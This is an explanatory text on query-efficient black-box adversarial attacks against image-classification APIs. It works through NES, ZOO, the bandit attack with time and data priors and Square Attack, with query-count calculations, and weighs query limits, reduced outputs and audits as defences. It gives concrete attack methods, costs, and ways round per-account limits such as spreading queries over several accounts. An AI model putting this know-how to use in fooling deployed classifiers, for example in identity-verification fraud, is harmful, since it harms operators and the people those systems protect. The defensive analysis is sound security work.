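# Query-efficient black-box attacks that use prior knowledge, and how query limits and audits counter them

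## Black-box attacks, query counts and the operator's three controls

In a black-box attack, someone who cannot see a machine-learning model's parameters tries to fool or copy the model by sending it inputs and reading its answers. Each input, together with its answer, is one query. Any company that offers a model over the internet gives its customers this access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have.

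Queries are the attacker's main burden because they take time, often cost money, and leave a record in the operator's logs. Researchers therefore compare attacks by query count, and *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) rates an attack more highly the fewer queries it needs. An attacker who already knows something useful, such as how a similar model behaves or that neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, has a prior and can succeed with fewer queries. An operator needs to know roughly how many fewer to judge whether a cap of 1,000 queries a day protects a model.

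Suppose the operator runs an API that classifies photographs. A customer uploads a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and the API returns one of 1,000 labels, perhaps with probabilities. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each query contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which the API scales to lie between 0 and 1. This count is the dimension of the input, d. The crudest attacks probe the numbers one at a time, so the number of queries they need grows with d.

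### What the attacker is looking for

A classifier is a function f that turns an input x into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. A loss, L(x, y), is a number that measures how badly those scores fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the correct class is "tabby cat", the loss is 0.22 when the model gives it 80% and 0.92 when the model gives it 40%. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a margin, the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others, which drops below zero when the model gets the image wrong. An attacker can use either number to check whether the last change to the image helped.

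The gradient of the loss is a list of d slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly. Someone who holds the model can compute all 150,528 slopes at once. The standard attack in that case, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss and trims the total change back to an allowed size. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's answers or search without it.

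The search ends with an adversarial example: an image x′ that the model gets wrong although it differs from the original x by no more than a set amount. In symbols,

f's top class at x′ ≠ y, with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and every value of x′ between 0 and 1.

The subscript p specifies how to measure the change, and ε is the largest change allowed. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no single number may change by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, a common setting, each colour value may shift by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and all 150,528 values may shift at once. The ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the two images, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or all of them a little. With an ℓ2 limit of 4, the attacker can shift every value by about 2.6 steps, or move 16 values from one end of the scale to the other and leave the rest unchanged. Both limits are proxies for the requirement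 that a person should still see a cat.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is much harder. Researchers therefore tend to allow targeted attacks more queries. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) stopped their untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries, while in *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) allowed targeted attacks 100,000. A query count is close to meaningless unless the attack's goal and ε are reported with it.

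### What the attacker can see

With score access, the model's answer includes class probabilities or a loss value, so the attacker can learn from a query even if it doesn't change the top label. For example, a small change to the image might lower the probability of "tabby cat" from 0.80 to 0.79. With label-only access, the attacker sees only "tabby cat" until the image crosses the decision boundary, where the top label changes. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with an image that the model already labels as the attacker wants, and move it towards the original. Attacks that use scores are also called score-based attacks, and label-only attacks are also called decision-based attacks.

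Attacks that see only the label can need far more queries than attacks that see all the scores. For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues put the best label-only attack at about 20% success with 10,000 queries, whereas attacks that see all the scores succeed nearly every time. That 20% figure does not apply to all label-only attacks. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, cite SurFree, an untargeted label-only attack that can find an adversarial example in 500 queries or fewer.

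Many commercial APIs sit between the two and return scores for only the top few classes. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found one designed explicitly for this case. They built a stronger one, but when they gave it the top label and its score, it mostly did worse than an existing attack that ignored the score. This gap in the research does not protect an operator, because an attacker who cannot use the score can ignore it.

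Other attackers use a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target to which they have full access. They build the adversarial example on the surrogate, where they can compute gradients without querying the target, and submit it in the hope that it also fools the target. Such a transfer attack may need only a single query. Most of the computation happens on the attacker's side, where the operator cannot see it. In one targeted test by Suya and colleagues, running a transfer attack for longer on the attacker's side raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%. The surrogate may be a public model, or one that the attacker trained on similar data or on the target's own answers, which is a form of model copying. Training on the target's answers requires queries at the start, but as Ilyas and colleagues note, the attacker makes them only once and can use the resulting surrogate for every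 image attacked afterwards.

The term "black-box" is used loosely here. Much of the attack literature applies it whenever the target's parameters are hidden, but NIST would put an attacker who has data distributed like the target's training data in an intermediate "gray-box" class. A reader comparing two query counts needs to know what each attacker had before the first query more than which label applies.

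### Counting the cost

The basic measure is the success rate at a budget, which is the share of attempted images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of queries. Papers usually also report the mean number of queries, and most average only over the successes. This makes an attack that often fails look more efficient than it is, because the average excludes the hard images.

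Ilyas and colleagues tested two attacks on Inception v3, an image classifier with somewhat larger inputs than the running example's, under an ℓ∞ limit and with 10,000 queries per image. One attack, NES (natural evolution strategies), uses random probes to make a new estimate of the gradient at every step. The other carries over information from the previous step as a time prior.

| | NES | Attack with time prior |
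|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at 10,000 queries | 22.2% | 11.6% |
| Mean queries, own successes only | 1,735 | 1,781 |
| Mean queries, images that NES fooled | 1,735 | 1,214 |
| Mean queries per image attempted | about 3,570 | about 2,730 |
| Queries spent per adversarial example obtained | about 4,590 | about 3,090 |

The last two rows can be calculated from the first two, assuming every failed attack used its full 10,000 queries. The time prior halves the failures and uses 30% fewer queries on the images where both attacks can be compared, although it looks slightly worse on the usual measure, in the second row. If the second attack also succeeded on every image that NES did, its additional successes took about 5,900 queries each, which raised its average.

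A few images that need very many queries affect the median less than the mean. Five attacks that take 100, 150, 200, 300 and 9,000 queries have a mean of 1,950 and a median of 200. The median can also be calculated when some attacks fail, if the analyst counts each failure as "more than the budget" and more than half of the attacks succeed.

An operator who has to set a limit, though, needs the whole curve of success rate against query budget, especially the part at small budgets. Suya and colleagues observe that many untargeted attacks finish in under 100 queries when the attacker sees full scores. An attacker who can choose among inputs needs only enough queries for the easiest one. Suppose 5% of photographs can be attacked successfully within 100 queries, and a fraudster has 20 photographs that would all serve. Trying each for 100 queries takes 2,000 queries in total and gives a 64% chance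 of at least one success (if the photographs are independent), even if the median attack needs far more. A plain count also treats all queries as equal, although the attacker may lose an account over a flagged one.

### The three controls

A query limit caps how many queries one account, or all accounts together, may send in a given time. It is meant to make an attack too slow or too expensive to be worthwhile. Giving less informative answers, such as only a label instead of 1,000 probabilities, is meant to reveal less per query, so that the same attack needs more queries. A query audit checks the query history for signs of an attack and is meant to let the operator step in before the attack succeeds.

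These are old ideas in computer security. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) compares them to locking a login page after too many wrong passwords. The paper reviews four documented cases in which deployed models were attacked or exposed. In three of them, the attackers or testers could query the model as often as they liked through an interface the operator had deliberately provided, and the write-ups did not discuss monitoring or logging as a countermeasure.

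Much of the appeal of all three controls is that they don't change the model. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data, does harden the model itself, but in the tests by Eykholt and colleagues it cut accuracy on ordinary images from 93% to 83%. But the three controls don't fix the model's weaknesses. If an adversarial example built on a surrogate transfers to the model, the attacker needs only one query, which is within any limit and leaves no history to audit.

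An audit can also flag legitimate use. A true positive is an attack that the audit flags, and a false positive is a legitimate query, or a legitimate sequence of queries, that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate queries or sequences that are flagged. On an API that receives a million legitimate queries a day, a rate of 0.1% per query produces 1,000 false positives daily. A customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. It therefore matters a great deal whether a published rate is per query or per account.

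### What the operator has to know first

The choice among the controls depends on what the attacker stands to gain, because an attacker with more to gain will spend more on the attack. ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to NIST, mostly to obtain unemployment benefits. A man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the company's checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The expense of 10,000 queries is small compared with that sum.

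Nobody estimated gradients in either case. The same is true of the attacks on a commercial phishing-page detector that NIST describes. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images. This is weak evidence that attacks that need many queries are rarer in practice than in the literature, because an attack that worked well would have left the detector confident and would not have been in the sample.

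Operators also need to check which outputs their systems expose, because they may expose more than they intended. Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its spam model's outputs to the headers of the messages it scanned. Eykholt and colleagues recount that researchers sent it many emails, read the scores from the headers and trained a surrogate model on them. By contrast, a hospital's detector of improper access to records does not need to return outputs to outsiders, and an attacker who receives none cannot run any of the query-based attacks described here.

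A per-account query limit is less effective when accounts are easy to open. If each account is allowed 1,000 queries per day, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes ten days from one account but one day from ten accounts. Audits that keep a separate history for each customer have the same weakness. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that a detector has to compare each query with those of all users, which raises the question of how often honest users send similar queries.

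A detector's false positive rate depends on what normal traffic looks like. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight, which looks for near-identical inputs, on 10,000 small images, 4,890 voice commands and 117,577 photographs of landmarks, and it raised no false alarms. Even with none in 117,577 photographs, the true rate could be up to about 26 in a million at 95% confidence. These were also research test sets, whereas live customers resend a photograph after a timeout, upload consecutive frames of a video, or submit the same product picture in three crops. An operator whose customers do such things has to measure the false positive rate on the API's own logs.

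## Counting the queries an attack needs without prior knowledge

An attacker who has score access but no prior must estimate the gradient from the model's scores alone. The number of queries this takes is the baseline against which every prior is measured. It depends mainly on the input's dimension, d, and on how accurate the estimate has to be.

### Measuring one slope at a time

To find the slope of the loss in a direction v, an attacker can send the image, send it again after moving it a small distance δ in that direction, and compare the two losses. This is the finite-difference formula:

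slope along v ≈ [L(x + δv, y) − L(x, y)] / δ.

Suppose the loss on the cat photograph is 0.2231 and rises to 0.2235 when the attacker raises one colour value by 0.001. The slope for that value is about 0.0004 / 0.001 = 0.4. A smaller δ gives a more accurate slope in principle, but it also shrinks the difference between the two losses, until rounding and noise in the answers are larger than the difference itself.

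An attacker who does this for every colour value recovers the whole gradient. That takes one query for the unchanged image and one for each of the d values, or d + 1 in total, which is 150,529 in the running example. For Inception v3, whose inputs are 299 × 299 pixels, Ilyas and colleagues give a total of 268,204 in *Prior Convictions*. These queries yield the gradient at only one point, and projected gradient descent needs a new gradient after every step.

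*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), short for zeroth-order optimization, was the first attack to use finite differences in this way. It compares a small step forward with a small step back, which is more accurate but raises the number of queries for a full gradient to 2d, or 536,406. The attack therefore updates only 128 values at a time. In untargeted attacks on 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, it fooled Inception v3 88.9% of the time, using at most 192,000 slope estimates per image, or 384,000 queries at two per estimate.

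Even this count relied on a data prior. Chen and colleagues searched only for changes that fit on a 32 × 32 pixel grid, which they then stretched to full size, so they had 3,072 values to adjust instead of 268,203. They also ran a targeted attack on one difficult photograph, to get a "bagel" classified as a "grand piano", and enlarged the grid in stages. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds of 128 values each, or about 3.9 million queries.

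### How rough the gradient can be

Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a gradient estimate must be for a one-step attack to work. For each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, they computed the true gradient, kept the correct sign for a randomly chosen share of its values, and gave the rest random signs. They then shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.05 (about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale), according to its sign. When the correct sign was kept for 20% of the values, the classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong.

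About half of the random signs were also right by chance, so roughly 60% of all the signs were right and 40% were wrong. For small changes, the effects on the loss add up, so the wrong signs cancel part of the effect of the right ones. On average, this leaves a fifth of the increase that a perfect set of signs would produce, which is enough for the attack to succeed on many images.

The researchers took the correct signs from the true gradient, so the experiment measures how much error an attack can tolerate but gives little information about how many queries an attack needs. An attacker who measured 20% of the slopes one by one would need about 30,000 queries in the running example. The 60% may also include some images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

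### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Since a rough gradient will do, the attacker's task is to get the best rough gradient from a small number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues call this the gradient estimation problem. If g is the true gradient, the attacker looks for a vector ĝ of length 1 that maximizes

E[ĝ · g],

where the dot stands for the inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and E for the average over the method's random choices. The inner product equals the length of g times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The attacker can't change the length of g, so the problem is to get the highest expected alignment.

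Natural evolution strategies, or NES, does this by changing all the values at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, brought the method to black-box attacks. The attacker draws a list u of d random numbers from a bell curve, queries the model at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number, and obtains the slope along u from the difference. After m such pairs, the estimate is

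ĝ = (1 / 2σm) × the sum of [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

Each random direction counts in proportion to its slope, and a direction that lowers the loss counts in reverse.

With 50 noisy copies of the image per step, the NES attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images against Inception v3. These were targeted attacks with ε = 0.05, and they took a median of 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number needed to measure a single gradient value by value. Clarifai, which sold an image-recognition API, charged its heavier users from $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time. At that rate the median attack would cost about $28, and the bagel attack about $9,400. The NES paper estimates its advantage over ZOO at two to three orders of magnitude, but does not compare the two directly because ZOO limits the size of the change in a different way. Both attacks have since been superseded, and the bandit attack with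 priors outperformed NES within months.

NES is close to a much older method, least squares. Each measured slope is one linear equation about the gradient, so 100 slopes give 100 equations with 150,528 unknowns, and infinitely many gradients fit them all. Minimum-norm least squares picks the shortest. In geometric terms, this is the projection of the true gradient onto the measured directions: it keeps the part of the gradient that lies along those directions and sets the rest to zero. If the rows of a matrix A are the directions, scaled to a length of about 1, and y is the list of measured slopes, the two estimates are

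NES: Aᵀy  and  least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y.

The extra factor corrects for overlap between the directions. There is hardly any overlap in a space with d = 150,528 dimensions, because two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d ≈ 0.0026.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the inner products of the two estimates with g differ by at most of the order of √((k/d) · log³(k/p)) · ‖g‖², where k is the number of queries. This bound goes to zero as d grows, but it is very loose for real images. For k = 100 and d = 300,000, they calculate a bound of 1.25 ‖g‖², although the difference can never exceed ‖g‖². The two estimates are still nearly equivalent in practice. By standard results on random matrices, the difference is about 5% for 100 directions in the running example.

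An attacker can also make the directions exactly perpendicular. Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues prove in *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) that this gives a lower mean squared error than independent random directions. The gain is small with so few directions in so large a space, but perpendicular directions make the expected alignment easy to calculate.

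### What 100 directions reveal

Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, derive the expected alignment from symmetry. Scale g to length 1, since only its direction matters, and let u₁, …, u_q be q random perpendicular directions of length 1. The projection of g onto them is the sum of the pieces (g · uᵢ)uᵢ. By Pythagoras, its squared alignment with g is

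(g · u₁)² + (g · u₂)² + … + (g · u_q)².

Now take a single random direction u and any set of d perpendicular axes. The squares of u's components along the axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square has the same expected value, 1/d. If g is one of the axes, it follows that (g · u)² has an expected value of 1/d. Each of the q directions is equally likely to point anywhere when considered on its own, even though the set is perpendicular, so the same holds for every term in the sum. Therefore

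E[alignment²] = q/d.

For q = 100 and d = 150,528, the expected squared alignment is about 0.00066, which corresponds to an alignment near 0.026. The estimate is therefore nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, at an angle of about 88.5 degrees. Across random draws, the alignment typically falls within 7% of 0.026.

| Directions measured (q) | Expected squared alignment | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
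| 1 | 0.0000066 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.00066 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0066 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.26 |
| 37,632 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 1 |

To make the alignment ten times better, the attacker has to measure a hundred times as many directions. Measuring q directions takes q + 1 queries if the attacker compares each one with the same starting image, and 2q if the attacker queries a pair of images for each direction, as in NES.

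Measuring q randomly chosen colour values gives the same average, q/d. But if a few values account for most of the gradient, the attacker will usually miss them and occasionally hit one, so the result varies much more than with random directions.

### Why weak estimates add up

An alignment of 0.026 is small but still useful to the attacker. A step in a random direction is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. After 100 measurements, the attacker knows which way the loss increases along each measured direction, so a small enough step along the estimate will almost always raise the loss a little.

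Suppose the gradient stays the same for 100 steps and the attacker measures 100 new directions before each one. Each step moves 0.026 of its length along the gradient and almost its full length sideways. Over 100 steps, the movement along the gradient adds up to 2.6 step lengths. The sideways movements point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving about √100 = 10 step lengths. The total change has an alignment of 2.6 / √(2.6² + 10²), or about 0.25, which is nearly what the attacker would get by measuring 10,000 directions at the starting point and taking one large step. As long as the total number of directions, Q, is small compared with d, the alignment is about √(Q/d) however the attacker divides the directions among steps.

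Cheng and colleagues reach a similar result without a fixed gradient. If the attacker matches the length of each step to the measured slope, the expected gain per step is at least

E[alignment²] × ‖g‖² / 2M,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the unscaled gradient at that point and M is a constant that depends on the step size and on how fast the gradient can change. With ten times as many directions per step, the guaranteed gain is ten times as large and so is the cost. The number of steps is proportional to d/q and each step costs about q queries, so q drops out of the bound on the total, which is proportional to d. The bound on a single step only requires that the gradient change gradually. The guarantee for a whole run also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so it is a guide to how costs scale and can't predict a particular attack.

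In practice, q still matters somewhat. With one direction per step, the query for the new starting image doubles the number of queries, whereas with 50 it adds 2%. With several thousand, the attacker uses many queries to estimate a gradient that will be out of date after the next step.

Measured query counts vary widely around this scale. Cheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, which are 28 × 28 greyscale images, so d = 784. The plain random-direction attack needed a median of 777 queries, almost exactly d, and 1,596 when they halved the step size. The median for NES on Inception v3 was only 4% of that model's d. The models and set-ups differ, but the ratio of queries to d varies more than twentyfold between these attacks, so an operator can't work out how many queries an attack needs from the input size alone.

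Operators can make a better estimate because they have the model and can compute true gradients. For example, they can repeat the sign experiment on the API's own images and find the share s of correct signs at which an image flips. A query-based attack must then reach an alignment of roughly s, which takes about s² × d directions if the gradient changes little along the way and its entries roughly follow a bell curve. In the running example, s = 0.2 gives about 6,000 directions and s = 0.1 about 1,500.

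These numbers are probably too high, because an attacker who takes many steps can follow the gradient as it changes. For Inception v3, s = 0.2 gives about 10,700 directions, but NES averaged 1,735 queries on the images it fooled in the untargeted test. An operator who sets a limit should also run an NES attack against the model and use the lower of the two counts.

### The gradient as a complete unknown

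Combining the same answers differently would not help much. Ilyas and colleagues prove that if the answers contain normally distributed random errors, least squares has the lowest variance of any estimator that is right on average. This result applies when there are as many measurements as unknowns. When there are far fewer measurements, they cite an older theorem showing that the minimum-norm estimate has the smallest expected error among all estimates that fit the answers exactly.

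Cheng and colleagues also show that an attacker can get no better alignment with the gradient than by projecting it onto the measured directions. A vector that also pointed elsewhere would need another query to measure the slope along it, and the attacker could then add that direction to the set and project again. All these results are about estimating one gradient from a given set of measurements, so they do not rule out a faster attack that never estimates a gradient.

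They also leave open which directions to measure. If the gradient is equally likely to point anywhere, the choice makes no difference, because its expected squared alignment with any q perpendicular directions is q/d. The baseline depends on this assumption, so it describes an attacker who has no reason to expect the gradient, a list of 150,528 numbers, to point in one direction more than another.

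An attack could beat the baseline with compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that can recover a long list of numbers from few measurements if most of the numbers are close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues looked for this pattern in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, representing the gradients as pixels, as wavelets (small wave patterns at different scales) and as principal components (the patterns that vary most across the data). None of these representations concentrated most of the gradient in a small number of entries.

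Gradients have other kinds of structure, however, and an attacker who knows about it can avoid querying unlikely directions. For example, if the gradient lay entirely within the 3,072 dimensions of the ZOO grid, 100 directions chosen within those dimensions would give an alignment of about √(100/3,072) = 0.18 instead of 0.026. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to measure about 4,900 directions to do as well.

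## How time and data priors lower the count

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours and similar gradient values. The gradient also changes gradually as an attack modifies the image. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues measured both regularities in the gradient and built the bandit attack, which uses them as priors. The attack needs neither a surrogate model nor any of the target's training data, so an operator should assume that anyone with score access can use both priors.

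### Evidence that the gradient is predictable

To test the time prior, the researchers ran NES on 1,000 random ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step. Successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while two random directions would have a similarity near zero. The gradients stayed correlated even with much longer steps, up to an ℓ2 length of 4, a typical limit for the total perturbation in an attack.

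For the data prior, they divided the gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles k pixels wide and replaced each value with the average over its tile, separately for each colour. The tiled gradient stayed fairly well aligned with the original even when the tiles were large. An attacker who looks only for the tiled gradient has k² times fewer unknowns. With 6-pixel tiles, the running example has about 4,200 slopes to estimate instead of 150,528.

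### What each prior is worth in theory

Two idealised calculations, neither of which appears in *Prior Convictions*, give a sense of how much these regularities could save.

Let c be the cosine similarity between a gradient and its tiled version. Averaging over tiles is a projection, so c² is the share of the gradient's squared length that survives it. Only d/k² unknowns remain. If the attacker measures q random directions made up of whole tiles, the expected squared alignment with the tiled gradient is q divided by d/k², and with the true gradient it is

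E[alignment²] = c² × qk²/d = (ck)² × q/d.

Without tiles, the squared alignment is q/d, so tiles help whenever c is greater than 1/k. For 6-pixel tiles this threshold is 0.17, which is low because even a gradient with no spatial structure would have a c of about 1/k. If c is 0.5, the tiles multiply the squared alignment by 9, and 100 directions give an alignment of 0.077 instead of 0.026.

Operators can measure c on their own models by computing true gradients and averaging them over tiles of several sizes. The tile size with the largest ck helps an attacker most. But an estimate made of tiles can't have an alignment above c, however many queries the attacker makes, and Cheng and colleagues point out that restricting a search in this way can exclude the best solution.

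The second calculation concerns the time prior. Suppose that the attacker's last estimate had a squared alignment of C, and that the new gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the old one. If the errors in the estimate are unrelated to the way the gradient turned, the old estimate has a squared alignment of about 0.9² × C = 0.81C with the new gradient. The attacker measures the slope along the old estimate and along q new random directions, which add about q/d. The squared alignment therefore settles where

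C = 0.81C + q/d, or C = (q/d) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 × q/d.

The 100 directions measured in the current step count in full, the 100 from the previous step count as 81, the 100 before that as 66, and so on, up to a total of 526. In the running example, this total raises the alignment from 0.026 to 0.059. The attacker reaches 88% of the total in ten steps.

Cheng and colleagues give the exact rule for adding any prior direction to q random ones. If D is the squared alignment of the prior with the gradient,

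E[alignment²] = D + (1 − D) × q/(d − 1).

This is never less than q/d. A useless time prior therefore only adds one query per step, whereas badly chosen tiles can make an attack fail.

Successive gradients resemble each other partly because the steps are short, so the factor of 5.3 does not mean 5.3 times fewer queries. In the analysis by Cheng and colleagues, a step one-tenth as long as the best one guarantees that the old estimate keeps at least 0.81 of its squared alignment. But such a short step makes only 19% of the progress that the best step length would make with the same estimate. Since 5.3 × 0.19 ≈ 1, the time prior only makes up for the short steps. At the best step length, their bound guarantees no benefit from the prior.

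Attackers don't know the best step length, which changes during the attack. In the attacks by Cheng and colleagues on handwritten digits, the time prior reduced the median number of queries from 777 to 484. When they halved the step length, the plain attack needed 1,596 queries and the attack with the time prior needed 572. At a quarter of the original length, the median with the time prior was still only 704. The time prior may therefore help attackers more than the saving at the original length suggests, because tuning the step length on someone else's API also takes queries, which researchers rarely count.

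### Inside the bandit attack

In bandit optimization, a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only that action's loss. Ilyas and colleagues treat gradient estimation as a bandit problem in which the action is a guess at the gradient and the loss is the negative inner product of the guess with the true gradient. The attacker can't compute this inner product directly, so they estimate it with the finite-difference formula.

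The attack keeps a running guess, the latent vector v, which starts at zero and carries over from one step to the next. In each round the attacker draws a list of random numbers u and forms two guesses, v + δu and v − δu. The attacker then moves the image x a small distance s along each guess, queries the model at both points, and shifts v towards the guess with the higher loss:

new v = v + η × [L(x + s(v + δu), y) − L(x + s(v − δu), y)] / (δs) × u.

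The constant η sets how fast v changes. Finally, the attacker moves the image one step in the direction of v, trims the total change to the allowed size, and starts the next round from there.

Because both guesses contain v, it largely cancels out of the difference, which leaves the slope along u. Each update therefore adds to v roughly the information NES would get from a single pair of queries. NES discards its estimate after each step and builds a new one. In the ℓ∞ tests, Ilyas and colleagues gave NES 100 queries per step, so it could take at most 100 steps within 10,000 queries. The bandit attack takes a step after every two queries and gets up to 5,000. If the attacker also checks after every step whether the image already fools the model, each step uses three queries. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) included this check in a similar attack on video. An operator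 who reproduces the attack should count all three queries, since each would appear in the logs.

To add the data prior, the attack gives v one value per tile and colour, and stretches it to full size before each query. With 6-pixel tiles, v has about 7,500 values for Inception v3 instead of 268,203. The attack updates v with the simple addition shown above under an ℓ2 limit, but under an ℓ∞ limit it uses a multiplicative update that keeps every value of v between −1 and 1.

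### What the bandit attack saved

Ilyas and colleagues tested three attacks on Inception v3 with 10,000 random ImageNet images, allowing each attack up to 10,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded if it made the model give any wrong label.

| | NES | Time prior | Time and data priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ℓ∞ limit** | | | |
| Failure rate | 22.2% | 11.6% | 4.6% |
| Mean queries, own successes only | 1,735 | 1,781 | 1,117 |
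| Mean queries, images that NES fooled | 1,735 | 1,214 | 703 |
| Queries spent per adversarial example obtained | about 4,590 | about 3,090 | about 1,600 |
| **ℓ2 limit** | | | |
| Failure rate | 34.4% | 30.4% | 15.5% |
| Mean queries, own successes only | 2,938 | 2,690 | 1,858 |
| Mean queries, images that NES fooled | 2,938 | 2,421 | 999 |
| Queries spent per adversarial example obtained | about 8,180 | about 7,060 | about 3,690 |

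The last row for each limit again counts 10,000 queries for every failed attack. By this measure, using both priors reduces queries by 65% under ℓ∞ and 55% under ℓ2.

The tiles account for more of the saving than the time prior. On the images that NES fooled, the time prior alone saved 30% of queries under ℓ∞ and 18% under ℓ2. Adding tiles then reduced the remaining queries by 42% and 59%, respectively. This fits the theory of Cheng and colleagues, in which the time prior mostly corrects a poor choice of step length. Both savings are far smaller than the idealised factors of 5.3 and 9, which together would reduce queries by a factor of almost 50. The measured factor on the same images was 2.5 to 2.9. Operators therefore need a test to find out how much priors help, because the formulas explain only why they help.

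The paper's text reports better results for the attack than its own table does. It says that the attack with both priors fails six times less often than NES under ℓ∞ and three times less often under ℓ2, but the failure rates in the table give factors of 4.8 and 2.2. It also says that, on the images NES fooled, the attack is 2.5 times more query-efficient under ℓ∞ and 5 times more under ℓ2. The table supports the ℓ∞ figure but gives 2.9 for ℓ2.

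Ilyas and colleagues then attacked two other ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, with the settings they had tuned on Inception v3. Under ℓ∞, adding the priors lowered the failure rate from NES's 10.4% to 3.4% on ResNet-50 and from 10.5% to 8.4% on VGG16. On images where NES succeeded, the attack with priors used less than half as many queries for both classifiers. Under ℓ2, the failure rates on ResNet-50 were almost equal, at 10.1% for NES and 9.7% with the priors. On VGG16, the attack with priors failed more often than NES, at 17.2% against 11.6%.

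On the images where NES succeeded against VGG16 under ℓ2, the attack with priors used 1,219 queries on average and NES used 1,244. The first average must include images on which the attack with priors failed, because its successes took only 594 queries on average. Per adversarial example obtained, the attack with priors used slightly more queries than NES, about 2,670 compared with about 2,560. The paper nevertheless concludes that its best method "consistently outperforms NES". The settings may have been wrong for VGG16, or the tiles may have ruled out the changes that some images required. Either way, an attacker who can't tune against the target may gain little from these priors.

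Two other groups have since run the bandit attack with its published settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues roughly confirmed the ℓ∞ result on Inception v3, with 957 queries on average and 3.4% failures. On ResNet-50 under an ℓ2 limit of 5, they measured 939 queries and 6.8% failures. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) also attacked a ResNet-50, with changes averaging 5 in ℓ2 length, but reported 5,251 queries and 19.5% failures. A different cap or way of counting failures may explain part of this gap. Still, the query counts differ by a factor of more than five for the same attack on the same type of model, which is larger than most improvements that papers claim, so operators should be wary of basing a limit on one published count.

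### Attacks that build the structure into the search

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses the same knowledge about images but doesn't estimate a gradient. It changes a square patch of the image at random, sends one query, and keeps the change if the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. Then it tries another square.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly shifting each colour in a stripe up or down by the full ε. Each square added after that also shifts each colour by plus or minus ε. Every colour value therefore always differs from the original by as much as the limit allows, unless it was already close to 0 or 1. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, which is about 50 × 50 pixels in the running example. The attack halves their area eight times on a fixed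 schedule, and they are about 3 × 3 after 8,000 of its 10,000 queries.

Square changes suit the way most image classifiers work. A convolutional network scans the image with small filters, for example 3 × 3 pixels, and a change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter. A 3 × 3 filter fits entirely inside a 6 × 6 square in 16 positions. It fits inside a 3 × 12 strip, which has the same area, in only 10 positions, and it doesn't fit inside a 2 × 18 strip at all. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that no other shape of the same area contains more filter positions than a square. Their argument covers only the network's first layer and doesn't show that squares are best for the network as a whole.

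An ablation study tested the idea by removing one component at a time. The attacks targeted ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, with ε = 0.05 and the usual cap of 10,000 queries.

| Shape of each change | Sign of the shift | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Random for every value | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | Same throughout each colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for every value | 153 | 15 |
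| Rectangle | Same throughout each colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same throughout each colour | 73 | 11 |

This measures the effect of a data prior more cleanly than the bandit results do, because all five versions succeeded on every image, so a changing failure rate can't distort the averages. Using the prior that nearby pixels should change together reduced the mean query count by a factor of 5.5. The stripes also helped. When the final version started from random noise instead, it had a mean of 91 queries and a median of 26.

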